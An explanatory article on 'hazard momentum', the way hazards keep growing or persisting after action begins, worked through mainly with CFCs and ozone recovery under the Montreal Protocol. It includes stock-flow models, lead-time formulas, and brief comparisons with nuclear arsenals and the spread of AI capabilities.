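# How hazards keep growing after action begins: CFCs, nuclear weapons and AI capabilities

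## Why damage can continue after action begins

Governments that act against a hazard seldom stop it at once. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, stay in the air for decades after factories stop making them. The world's nuclear arsenals roughly doubled after the first treaty to limit nuclear tests. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems became far more capable, and reached many more users, while legislators were still drafting rules for them. Hazard momentum is a convenient name for the growth or persistence of a hazard after action against it has begun. The name describes a pattern and doesn't imply a physical law, since the three cases have quite different causes.

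This pattern matters mainly for deciding when to act. If a hazard will keep growing for ten years after the first effective rule, a government that waits until the hazard is barely tolerable has waited too long.

### Hazard, exposure and harm

The harm a hazard does depends both on how much of it there is and on exposure, the contact between the hazard and whatever it can injure. In the ozone case, the hazard is the amount of ozone-destroying gas in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the ozone. The gas thins the ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and the skin and eyes of people outdoors. The harm is the additional skin cancer and cataracts, along with damage to crops and ecosystems. Someone who wears a hat has less exposure, and so on average less harm, even when the amount of gas stays the same.

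Stored warheads injure nobody, so an arsenal can double without causing more deaths. Nuclear tests, however, did cause harm through radioactive fallout. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and fallout declined. The harm from testing therefore fell while the hazard, measured by the number of warheads, rose.

The gap between hazard and damage is even wider for AI, because its capabilities are also useful. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them. The harm depends on who uses the model, for what purpose, and how well potential victims have protected themselves. AI capability counts as a hazard only because it can cause harm, so a rise in capability doesn't measure the damage done.

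### Stocks and flows

A stock is the amount of something that exists at a given moment: litres of water in a bathtub, tonnes of gas in the air, warheads in an arsenal. A flow is the rate at which something adds to the stock or takes away from it, so its unit always includes time, as in litres per minute or tonnes per year. If S is the stock, I the inflow and O the outflow, then

dS/dt = I − O

The level rises when inflow exceeds outflow, falls when outflow exceeds inflow, and stays the same when they are equal.

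Suppose the tap delivers 20 litres a minute and the drain removes 10, so the water rises by 10 litres a minute. If somebody turns the tap down by a quarter, to 15 litres a minute, the water still rises by 5 litres a minute. The level starts to drop only when the tap runs slower than 10 litres a minute. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) points out that public debt behaves in the same way. A government that shrinks its deficit still adds to its debt, and the debt falls only when the government runs a surplus.

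Many real drains remove a fixed share of the stock each year, not a fixed amount. Chemical breakdown of a gas works roughly this way, because doubling the number of molecules in the air doubles the number that break up. Suppose there are 300 units of an imaginary gas in the air, 1% of the gas disappears each year, and factories emit 10 units a year. The air loses 3 units and gains 10, so the stock grows by 7. The table shows the result if the factories hold their emissions at various levels from then on.

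| Emissions per year | Change in the first year | Stock after 50 years | Level the stock approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no action) | +7 | about 575 | 1,000 |
| 5 (cut by half) | +2 | about 380 | 500 |
| 3 (cut by 70%) | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0 (complete stop) | −3 | about 180 | 0 |

If emissions are halved, the amount of the gas in the atmosphere is about a quarter higher after fifty years and still rising. Keeping it level requires a 70% cut. Even if emissions stop completely, three-fifths of the original gas is still in the air fifty years later.

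### How educated adults misread accumulation

All of this needs only subtraction, yet people get it wrong surprisingly often. John Sterman, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent much of his career documenting the error. In one of the simplest tests, Cronin and colleagues gave 173 graduate students a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% held a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They were asked when the most people entered and when the most people left. They were also asked when the store held the most people and when it held the fewest.

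The students could read the graph, since 96% correctly answered the question about entering and 95% the one about leaving. But only 44% found the minute when the store was fullest, and 31% the minute when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute required no calculation. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered afterwards, so the store was fullest where the two lines crossed. The most common mistake, which 29% of the students made, was to pick minute 8, when the gap between the lines was widest and the store was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. They also tried simpler graphs, other displays, familiar settings and incentives, but the failure persisted.

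The same confusion appears with an actual hazard. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, gave 212 MIT graduate students a plain description of how carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, taken from an official summary for policymakers. The students then saw a scenario in which the concentration rises slowly to 400 parts per million, about 8% above its level in 2000, and stabilises by 2100. They had to sketch the rate at which oceans and plants would remove the gas, and then the path of emissions that would produce the scenario. The instructions told them that emissions were about double the rate of removal. Because the concentration rises whenever emissions exceed removal, a correct sketch had to bring emissions down until the two were equal. But 84% of the students drew something that broke the rules of accumulation, and nearly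 two-thirds had the concentration holding steady while emissions stayed permanently above removal.

The heuristic does work when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too and the two curves have the same shape. People who have watched a hazard grow this way have seen the stock and flow rise together for years, so they have had no chance to learn that the two can move differently. This happens when action curbs the inflow, which is also when policymakers need to predict the stock.

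Teaching reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. In *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023) studied 90 students at an Indian institute of technology, of whom between 16% and 20% had answered the department store's stock questions correctly. They randomly assigned half of the students to a five-month course on modelling such systems. On eight later problems, four set halfway through the course and four at its end, the trained students answered correctly 64% of the time, against 27% for the others. On the final four, after 42 hours of instruction, about a fifth of the trained students' answers were still wrong, against roughly three-quarters of the others'.

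The student sketches are weak evidence that ministers make the same mistake, because ministers have advisers and more than the ten minutes the students had. The evidence applies more directly to the public, whose support ministers need. Sterman and Booth Sweeney connect the error to a common attitude in surveys, that climate change is serious but large cuts can wait until the damage is clearer. Waiting seems prudent to someone who expects the stock to follow the flow promptly.

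### From warning to falling harm

Accumulation explains why the stock falls later than the flow. Changing the flow also takes time, because a warning must first lead to a decision and the decision to a rule in force. The flow falls after that, followed by the stock and then the harm.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, issued its first global statement on the risks of ozone depletion in 1975 (WMO, 2025). In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer but set no binding limits on any gas. They adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and the protocol entered into force at the start of 1989. Worldwide emissions of the main CFCs began a lasting fall at about that time. The response lag, the time from a credible warning until action reduces the flow, was therefore about fourteen years.

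The stock of ozone-destroying substances in the stratosphere over Antarctica took longer to fall. It peaked only around 2000 and has since come about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international scientific assessment projects that, if governments keep their present policies, ozone will return to its 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 91 years after the first WMO statement.

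People can shorten each of the delays before emissions fall. Negotiators can agree sooner, parliaments can ratify faster, and manufacturers can bring in substitutes earlier, although converting a factory that needs new machinery takes time. Once CFCs have escaped, their removal depends on how many years the air takes to carry them up into the stratosphere and how fast sunlight breaks them apart there. Governments have no practical way to speed this up. People can still limit some of the harm. A skin cancer may appear decades after the sunburn, and nobody can shorten that delay, but people can reduce their exposure immediately by staying in the shade.

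The balance between human and physical delay is different for other hazards. States can choose how fast to dismantle their warheads, up to the capacity of the plants that take them apart. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Falling harm is also the hardest part of the chain to observe, because other causes mask it. The 2025 ozone hole was small and short-lived. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) from CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado. Scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the pole. They said the hole would have been larger without the international cuts, and that recovery is still on track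 for later this century. Anyone who judged the Montreal Protocol by a single year's hole would have reached opposite conclusions in 2025 and 2026.

### Three sources of momentum

CFCs keep damaging the ozone layer long after production stops because the main ones last roughly 50 to 100 years in the atmosphere. Industrialised countries ended almost all production by 1996, but much of the gas then in the air is still there.

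Nuclear weapons kept accumulating after the 1963 test ban treaty because it limited where its parties could test, but not how many warheads they could build. The world total roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

AI capabilities grow through copying and improvement. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and by the time it became law in 2024, developers had released several generations of much stronger models. Some were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. The bathtub analogy fits this case only loosely. Unlike water flowing into a tub, a copied model also stays where it was, and every copy can be copied again. Improvement raises what the best system can do rather than adding more of the same substance. Measuring AI's growth therefore means tracking both the level of the best models and the number of people who have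 access to any given level.

Only the persistence of what already exists can prolong a hazard without further human action. If everyone involved stopped work tomorrow, the chlorine from CFCs would still take decades to clear, and existing warheads and downloaded AI models would remain. But no arsenal would gain a warhead and no AI model would improve, because that growth depends on people continuing to choose it.

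Growth that depends on people's choices can still be hard to stop. Each superpower built warheads partly because the other was building them, and an AI developer that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. When many parties each have a reason to continue, their separate choices can persist for years, as steadily as a chemical process. A better rule could achieve more against such choices, however. A wider agreement in 1963 could in principle have capped the number of warheads that same year, though Washington and Moscow might not have signed it, whereas no agreement in 1987 could have removed the CFCs already in the air.

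## CFCs: gases that outlast their production

The CFCs in the air in 1987 had built up slowly and would take even longer to disappear. The two most important were CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to blow insulating foam, and CFC-12, which they used mainly as a refrigerant. Both gases also went into spray cans.

### From the factory to the ozone layer

A CFC molecule cannot harm the ozone layer while it is sealed inside a product. The propellant in a spray can usually escapes within a year or two of manufacture. Refrigerant may stay in its circuit for a decade or more, until a pipe leaks or somebody scraps the machine, and foam in a building's walls can hold some of its gas for half a century. The CFCs still held in equipment and foam are known as the bank. Production adds to the bank and leaks slowly drain it, so emissions continue after production ends.

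A CFC molecule that escapes enters the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere. Winds spread it around the hemisphere where it was released in a month or two, and across the equator within about a year. Many pollutants dissolve in rain or react with other gases within days or months, but CFCs do neither, so almost nothing at this height destroys them. This stability also made them attractive as refrigerants, because they don't burn or poison people.

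Sunlight breaks up CFCs high in the stratosphere, and no other process removes much of them from the atmosphere. Air rises slowly into the stratosphere over the tropics and then drifts towards the poles, taking about three years on average to reach the stratosphere of the middle latitudes and five to six to reach the Antarctic. Much of it sinks again before it gets high enough for sunlight to break up the CFCs it carries, so a molecule may make the trip several times.

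Higher up, ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom from the molecule. The atom then destroys ozone in a pair of reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule and passes it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom that can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in an inactive compound such as hydrogen chloride. Over the following years these compounds sink into the lower air, and rain washes them out.

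Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. In winter, a vortex isolates the air there, which gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the inactive compounds back into active chlorine. When sunlight returns in spring, reactions involving this chlorine destroy most of the ozone in part of the lower stratosphere within weeks. The chlorine may come from CFCs made many decades earlier.

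### Atmospheric lifetime and the one-box model

The atmospheric lifetime of a gas is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting amount if emissions stop. The best estimates are 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. CFC-12 lasts longer because it takes shorter-wavelength light to break it down, and little of that light penetrates below the upper stratosphere. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the international review behind the recovery dates given earlier, also gives CFC-12 a lifetime of more than 100 years. About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on the review, and NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, is one of its five sponsors.

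The simplest model of such a gas treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box. If S is the amount in the air, E the emissions per year and τ the lifetime, then

dS/dt = E − S/τ

The last term is a drain that removes a fixed share of the stock, 1/τ, each year. If emissions stop completely, E is zero and the solution is

S(t) = S₀ e^(−t/τ)

After one lifetime the exponent is −1, and e⁻¹ is about 0.37, which gives the 37% in the definition. For CFC-12, ten years without any emissions multiply the stock by e^(−10/102), or about 0.91. So even if all emissions stopped immediately, the amount of gas would fall by only about 9% in the first decade.

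The same equation shows how large a cut has to be before the stock stops rising. Suppose emissions have grown at a steady rate g for a long time. The stock then grows at that rate too, so dS/dt equals gS, and the equation becomes gS = E − S/τ. Rearranging gives

S = Eτ/(1 + gτ)

If S is the stock of gas in the air and τ is its lifetime, S/τ breaks down each year. When emissions E have been growing steadily at rate g, this equals E/(1 + gτ). The stock stops rising only if emissions fall to this amount, which is 1/(1 + gτ) of their former level. With growth of 5% a year and a lifetime of 102 years, gτ is 5.1, so emissions must fall to 1/6.1, or about 16%, of what they were, a cut of 84%. The cut is so large because, when emissions grow fast, most of the gas in the air is recent and little of it has had time to break down.

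The table shows both formulas applied to the two main CFCs and to methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent that also destroys ozone but lasts only about five years.

| Gas | Lifetime (years) | Left after 10 years without emissions | Left after 50 years without emissions | Cut needed to stop the rise after long growth of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform | 5 | 14% | almost none | 20% |
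| CFC-11 | 52 | 83% | 38% | 72% |
| CFC-12 | 102 | 91% | 61% | 84% |

In the one-box model, CFC-12 would have declined by just under 4% between 2016 and 2020 if there had been no emissions. It declined by about 2.8%, according to NOAA's 2022 assessment. The difference implies that emissions were still replacing more than a quarter of the CFC-12 that sunlight destroyed, a decade after the worldwide ban on producing it for uses that release it.

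### Why a 50% cut could not stop the rise

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut both to 20% below those levels from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. Developing countries had ten years longer.

By the formula above, halving emissions is enough only when gτ is 1 or less, which means past growth of no more than about 1% a year for CFC-12 and 1.9% for CFC-11. Emissions had grown much faster than that for most of the period since the Second World War. Growth paused for several years after 1974, when spray-can sales fell and some governments banned CFC propellants, so the 84% figure is only approximate. But even growth of 3% a year would have required cuts of about 75% in CFC-12 and 61% in CFC-11.

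If the whole world had halved its CFC-12 emissions overnight after a long period of 5% annual growth, the amount in the atmosphere would have kept rising at about 40% of its previous pace. If emissions had then stayed at the new level, that amount would eventually have tripled. The 1987 agreement was weaker. It restricted production, so CFCs in existing products could go on leaking, and it allowed poorer countries to increase their use in the meantime. Simulations of a world without any treaty show far worse ozone loss, but the 1987 limits alone would only have slowed the accumulation.

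However, Article 6 of the protocol required governments to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using current scientific evidence. At the London meeting of 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000. They also added methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical, to the controls and created a fund to help developing countries. In Copenhagen two years later, they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

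These amendments raised the required cut in production from 50% to 100%, which ensured that emissions would eventually fall below the rate of removal, once enough of the bank had leaked away. Under the original limits, emissions could have stayed above that rate indefinitely.

Many manufacturers first switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These also contain chlorine, but most of each release breaks down in the lower atmosphere before it can reach the stratosphere. Between 2016 and 2020, chlorine from HCFCs was still rising by 2.5 parts per trillion a year (2.5 chlorine atoms for every trillion molecules of air). The total from all sources was then about 3,220 parts per trillion.

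### When the gases peaked

CFC emissions, weighted by their effect on ozone, peaked in 1987. The concentration of CFC-11 in the lower atmosphere peaked around 1994, and that of CFC-12 around 2003. Total chlorine peaked earlier, in 1993, because methyl chloroform has a short lifetime and the phase-out cut its concentration within a few years. This drop more than offset the continuing rise in CFC-12.

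Chlorine is only part of the problem, since bromine from fire-extinguishing gases (halons) and from the fumigant methyl bromide also destroys ozone. Atom for atom, bromine is about 60 to 65 times as effective. Scientists therefore combine the two in equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), a single figure for the ozone-destroying power of all the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. In simplified form,

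EESC(t) = Σ fᵢ (nᵢ + αmᵢ) xᵢ(t − Γ)

For each gas i, x is its concentration near the ground, n and m are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in a molecule, and α is how many times more effective a bromine atom is than a chlorine atom at destroying ozone, about 60 to 65. Γ is the time air takes to reach a given part of the stratosphere, and f is the share of the gas that has broken apart by then. Because Γ and f vary from place to place, EESC has no single global value or peak date. It peaked in the late 1990s over the middle latitudes and around 2000 over the Antarctic.

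By 2020, EESC had fallen about 15% from its peak in the middle latitudes and about 11% in the polar regions. Scientists usually measure recovery against the 1980 level, before the ozone hole appeared. EESC had fallen 37% of the way from its peak to that level in the middle latitudes and 23% of the way in the polar regions. These percentages are larger because the 1980 level was well above zero. WMO's figure of about a third for the Antarctic, mentioned earlier, is more recent.

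EESC leaves out some contributors to ozone loss, notably gases that last less than about six months and nitrous oxide, which comes largely from soils and fertiliser. It is therefore a good measure of what the treaty has achieved, but it doesn't cover everything that now threatens ozone.

### Banks

Ten years after production ends, a bank that leaks 4% of its contents a year still emits about two-thirds as much as it did at the start. Banks are now the largest remaining source of ozone-destroying gases controlled under the protocol. According to NOAA's 2022 assessment, if all human emissions of long-lived ozone-depleting substances stopped in 2023, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) in the middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level about 16 years sooner, mostly because the banks would stop leaking. This is an upper limit on what further controls could achieve. Engineers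 can recover and destroy the gas in a refrigerator, but much of the rest is inside the walls of buildings, where it is harder to recover.

Nobody has measured the banks directly. Analysts estimate them by subtracting past releases from past production, so small errors in either can accumulate over decades. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) combined production records and leak rates with measurements of the air to try to reduce these errors. It found larger banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 than earlier assessments had. Leaks from these banks could explain much of the emissions then observed, except for a rise in CFC-11 after 2012. The paper estimated that the leaks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years if nobody collects the gas.

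The 2022 assessment adopted a new way of modelling banks and projected that mid-latitude EESC would return six years later than the 2018 edition had projected. Most of that change came from larger bank estimates, which included gas already in foam and equipment that the earlier forecast had missed. Poor accounting can therefore put a government's plans for a persistent hazard off by years, even if nobody breaks a rule.

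### The unreported CFC-11

The rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012, which researchers reported in 2018, had a different explanation. All countries should by then have stopped producing the gas for foam and other uses that release it, so emissions should have declined as the bank shrank.

Rearranged as E = dS/dt + S/τ, the one-box equation lets researchers calculate emissions from a gas's concentration, its rate of change and its lifetime, without relying on what countries report. In practice they use models with more boxes to track air moving between hemispheres and altitudes, but the principle is the same. The concentration of CFC-11 was still falling, but from 2013 it fell more slowly, which meant that someone was emitting more of it.

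Annual global emissions of CFC-11 rose from about 57,000 tonnes in 2012 to about 78,000 in 2017, then fell to about 47,000 in 2020. Scientists used measurements from nearby monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The north-east of the country accounts for about 60% (±40 percentage points) of the global rise and about 60% (±30 points) of the fall. Its emissions of CFC-12 fell from about 3,300 tonnes in 2016 to 500 in 2019. Factories often make the two gases together, so this drop also suggests that an illicit source had closed.

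The new production had lasted several years before scientists identified it. Emissions then dropped within about two years. The gas that escaped will delay the return of mid-latitude equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) to its 1980 level by about a year.

More of the unreported CFC-11 may still escape. If the producers were supplying makers of insulating foam, as the assessment assumes, only 25% to 45% of it had escaped by 2019. The rest would have added between 146,000 and 1,320,000 tonnes to the bank. The assessment calculates that one million additional tonnes in the bank in 2020 would delay the return of EESC by almost four years. It estimates that the unreported production will delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years.

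Because estimates of normal leakage from banks are uncertain, measurements cannot establish whether all the illicit emissions have stopped. Many parts of the world, particularly the global South, also have few monitoring stations. In Kigali in November 2026, treaty members discussed adding stations, but they could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

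### Feedstocks, the legal exemption

A larger continuing source is legal. Chemical companies use ozone-destroying substances as feedstocks, raw materials that they convert into other chemicals. The Montreal Protocol has never limited production for this purpose, because in principle the reaction consumes the substance. Countries only have to report the quantities.

The exemption rested on two judgments that the treaty's technical advisers made in the 1990s. They estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of what they produced. They expected total emissions from this source to fall because a major use of carbon tetrachloride was to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, whose production was about to end.

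*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that both expectations were wrong. Reported feedstock use increased by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and typical leakage is now about 3.6% of production. Manufacture accounts for 2.5 percentage points of this leakage, distribution for 0.5 and conversion into the final product for 0.6. Higher leakage and greater use together make today's feedstock emissions nearly twenty times what a 0.5% loss from production in 2000 would have released.

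The first strong evidence came from carbon tetrachloride. Its emissions remained at several tens of thousands of tonnes a year after the 2010 ban on uses that release it. Losses of 0.5%, together with known leaks from landfills and plastics manufacture, could not account for that amount. Researchers eventually put its losses at 4.3%. For the other feedstocks, they compared emissions calculated from air measurements with the production that countries had reported, and found losses of 2% to 4%. A separate estimate, which added up losses at each stage of production and use, gave the 3.6%. The two methods rely on different data, so their agreement makes the result more credible.

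Reimann and colleagues then projected three scenarios from 2024. In the first, leakage continues at current rates and the use of each chemical follows its expected path. Use of carbon tetrachloride, for instance, grows by 4% a year until 2034 and then levels off. In the second, leakage drops immediately to about the 0.5% once assumed, and in the third, feedstock emissions stop. The table gives total emissions of the chemicals studied, from feedstocks and other sources, as the amount of CFC-11 that would do the same damage to ozone. The total in 2024 was 90,000 tonnes.

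| Feedstock leakage from 2024 | Emissions in 2050 (tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent) | Mid-latitude EESC returns to its 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates, typically 3.6% | 63,000 | 2073 |
| About 0.5% | 30,000 | 2066 |
| None | 15,000 | 2065 |

Current leakage therefore causes a delay of about seven years (range six to eleven) compared with the leakage originally assumed. The range for the 2073 date is 2072 to 2077. Carbon tetrachloride contributes most to the delay. A steady leak matters so much because, in the one-box model, a stock with constant emissions approaches Eτ instead of zero. Reimann and colleagues project that carbon tetrachloride and two HCFCs will stop declining by 2100.

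The main uncertainty is future demand. Carbon tetrachloride is used to make new refrigerants that replace hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which governments are phasing down because they warm the climate. One of the HCFCs is used to make a plastic for electric-car batteries. If all feedstock use kept growing until 2050 as it did over the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. Another uncertainty is how much halon-1301, a powerful ozone-depleting bromine compound, leaks. The central projection assumes 3.6%, but some evidence suggests 26%, which would add four years to the delay. The two low-leakage futures assume that every plant improved immediately in 2024, so some of the seven years of delay can no longer be avoided.

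NOAA's 2022 assessment estimated that eliminating all feedstock emissions would bring recovery forward by almost four years; in newer projections, the figure is eight. Ordinary regulation could reduce this part of the delay, unlike the part caused by CFC-12's lifetime, because the leaks come from chemical plants and supply chains that are operating now.

### When ozone itself will recover

The EESC dates describe the chemicals that destroy ozone, whereas the recovery dates given earlier describe the ozone column, the total amount of ozone above a given place. Those recovery dates are about 2040 between 60° north and 60° south, 2045 for the Arctic spring and 2066 for the Antarctic spring. The EESC projections also give 2066, by coincidence, for chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes if feedstock leakage is low. The seven-year feedstock delay cannot simply be added to the ozone dates.

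Outside the polar regions, ozone should return to its 1980 level decades before EESC does, because greenhouse gases also affect it. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and climate change alters the winds that distribute it. Ozone can therefore look normal while the air still contains much more chlorine than in 1980. Recovery dates also depend on the assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. Some newer models project that Antarctic ozone will recover around 2050 if the world does little about climate change, and in some scenarios tropical ozone stays below its 1980 level until at least 2100.

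The recovery observed so far is small. Between 2017 and 2020, the near-global ozone column was about 2% below its 1964–1980 average. It had grown by about 0.3% per decade since 1996, with an uncertainty as large as the trend. The evidence of recovery is much clearer over Antarctica in September and in the upper stratosphere, where ozone over the middle latitudes increased by 1.5% to 2.2% per decade after 2000. In the lower stratosphere over the middle latitudes, models simulate a slight recovery that observations have not shown. The full report of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year and may revise the 2022 dates.

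### The ozone holes of 2025 and 2026

The chemicals decline so slowly that weather can easily hide the effect on ozone. Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stratospheric Ozone* that the movement of air in the lower stratosphere is the main cause of variation in the ozone column over periods shorter than a year.

The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst, on 29 September, about 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, over a quarter less than the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. The hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres during the peak of the season, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

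In 2026 the ozone hole's average area was 25 million square kilometres, a third more than the year before. The hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, about 90% of the record area of September 2000. According to NOAA (2026), weather conditions had strengthened the polar vortex, which made the hole larger. Large-scale waves that normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the vortex were weak in August and September, which left a larger area cold enough for severe ozone loss.

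Ozone-depleting chemicals cannot explain why the ozone hole was larger in 2026 than in 2025. EESC over the poles fell by about 11% in the two decades after its peak, or roughly half a percent a year, so it was probably slightly lower in 2026. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. The change in weather between 2025 and 2026 had nearly twice that effect, increasing the average area by 6.3 million square kilometres.

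Even the timing of one year's ozone hole can be misleading. Newman sees it as a sign of healing that recent holes have tended to form later in the season, yet in 2025, a mild year, depletion began relatively early. Scientists therefore look for recovery in many years of records, particularly those from September, when Antarctic ozone responds most strongly to the fall in chlorine and bromine.

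## How growth rate sets the price of delay

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Emissions peaked thirteen years later, in 1987. The ozone layer thinned in that time, badly over Antarctica, but most of it survived. If a hazard grows faster, thirteen years may be too long to wait.

### Effective lead time

Suppose that a hazard stands at level H₀ when a credible warning arrives, and that it grows at a steady rate g. After t years its level is H₀e^(gt). Setting this equal to a dangerous level Hc and taking logarithms gives the time until the hazard becomes dangerous if nobody acts:

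t = ln(Hc/H₀)/g

The warning really gives less time than this. The hazard keeps growing at its old rate during the response lag L, and by the end of the lag it stands at H₀e^(gL). It then grows by a further factor m before it peaks, for example because banks are still leaking or some producers have not yet stopped. The peak is therefore mH₀e^(gL). At the old rate, growth by a factor of m would take ln(m)/g years, so that amount has to come off as well. What remains is the effective lead time:

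T = ln(Hc/H₀)/g − L − ln(m)/g

T is the extra time the response could take before the peak reached the dangerous level. A negative T means the hazard will pass that level even if the response runs on schedule.

A hazard that becomes dangerous at eight times its present level would reach that level in about 42 years if it grew at 5% a year. A response lag of 13 years, the interval between Molina and Rowland's warning and the peak in emissions, would leave about 29 years. If the hazard still grew by half after action began (m = 1.5), that growth would use up another 8 years, leaving about 20.

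If the hazard instead doubles every year, it reaches eight times its present level in three years. A response that takes only two years leaves one year. The later growth uses up seven months of it, so about five months remain.

The table extends the example to other growth rates, with Hc/H₀ and m unchanged.

| Growth of the hazard | Lead time if the response takes 13 years | Lead time if the response takes 2 years | Increase in the peak for each further year of delay |
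|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 43 years | 54 years | 3% |
| 5% a year | 20 years | 31 years | 5% |
| 7% a year | 11 years | 22 years | 7% |
| 12% a year | 1 year | 12 years | 13% |
| Doubling every year | none (11 years too late) | 5 months | 100% |

Faster growth shrinks two of the three terms in the formula but doesn't change L, because negotiators and legislators don't work faster when a hazard grows faster. If a hazard doubled every year and the response took thirteen years, the hazard would be at about a thousand times the dangerous level by the time the response took effect.

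Delay can also be useful because it gives people time to learn. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that holding a measure in reserve while learning more sometimes gives the best expected result, but that a fast-growing epidemic leaves effectively no time for this. A government with twenty years to act can use five of them for research, while one with five months has to decide mostly on what it already knows.

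### Where the formula goes wrong

Growth rates change. Production of CFC-11 grew by about 17% a year between 1960 and 1974, and that of CFC-12 by about 12%, according to *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007). Even at 12% a year, production would have more than quadrupled between 1974 and 1987. Instead, total CFC production fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979, as spray-can sales slumped, and then rose to 1,170,000 by 1987, an average increase of only about 2% a year since 1974. A forecast for 1987 would have been far too high if it extended the growth before 1974, and too low if it was based on the decline of the late 1970s.

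The dangerous level is also often unknown. If it is half of what people think, the hazard will reach it one doubling time sooner than they expect. At 5% growth a year, that is 14 years sooner, which would cut the lead time in the example from 20 years to less than 7. For the hazard that doubles every year, it is one year sooner, more than the five months available.

This happened with ozone. In the 1970s scientists expected noticeable depletion only around the mid-21st century (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, 2021). Nobody knew that a hole would open over Antarctica once equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) there reached about 2,000 parts per trillion. When British scientists reported the hole in 1985, the level was already well above that.

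The formula describes the hazard, and harm may not rise in proportion to it. Harm can level off. By 2000, chlorine was already destroying all the ozone each spring at the altitude where Antarctic ozone used to be most plentiful, so more chlorine could do further damage only above and below that layer. Harm can also jump suddenly, which no one would expect from a steady growth rate.

### Simulations of a world without the treaty

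Researchers have assumed different growth rates when simulating what would have happened to the ozone layer if CFCs had kept growing. Prather, Midgley and Rowland (1996), in *The ozone layer*, assumed growth of 5–7% a year from 1974. Their model had two dimensions, latitude and altitude, and held temperatures and winds fixed. In the simulation, chlorine in the stratosphere reached about 9,000 parts per trillion by 2002, roughly two and a half times its real peak. Global ozone loss reached 10% by 1999. They ended the simulation there because losses that large would have changed the temperatures and winds.

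Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) removed this limitation in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. They used a three-dimensional NASA model in which chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds affect one another, and let production of ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year from 1974. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Shortly before 2040, the global average ozone column fell below 220 Dobson units, the level scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060 sunburning radiation in northern mid-latitude summers had more than doubled.

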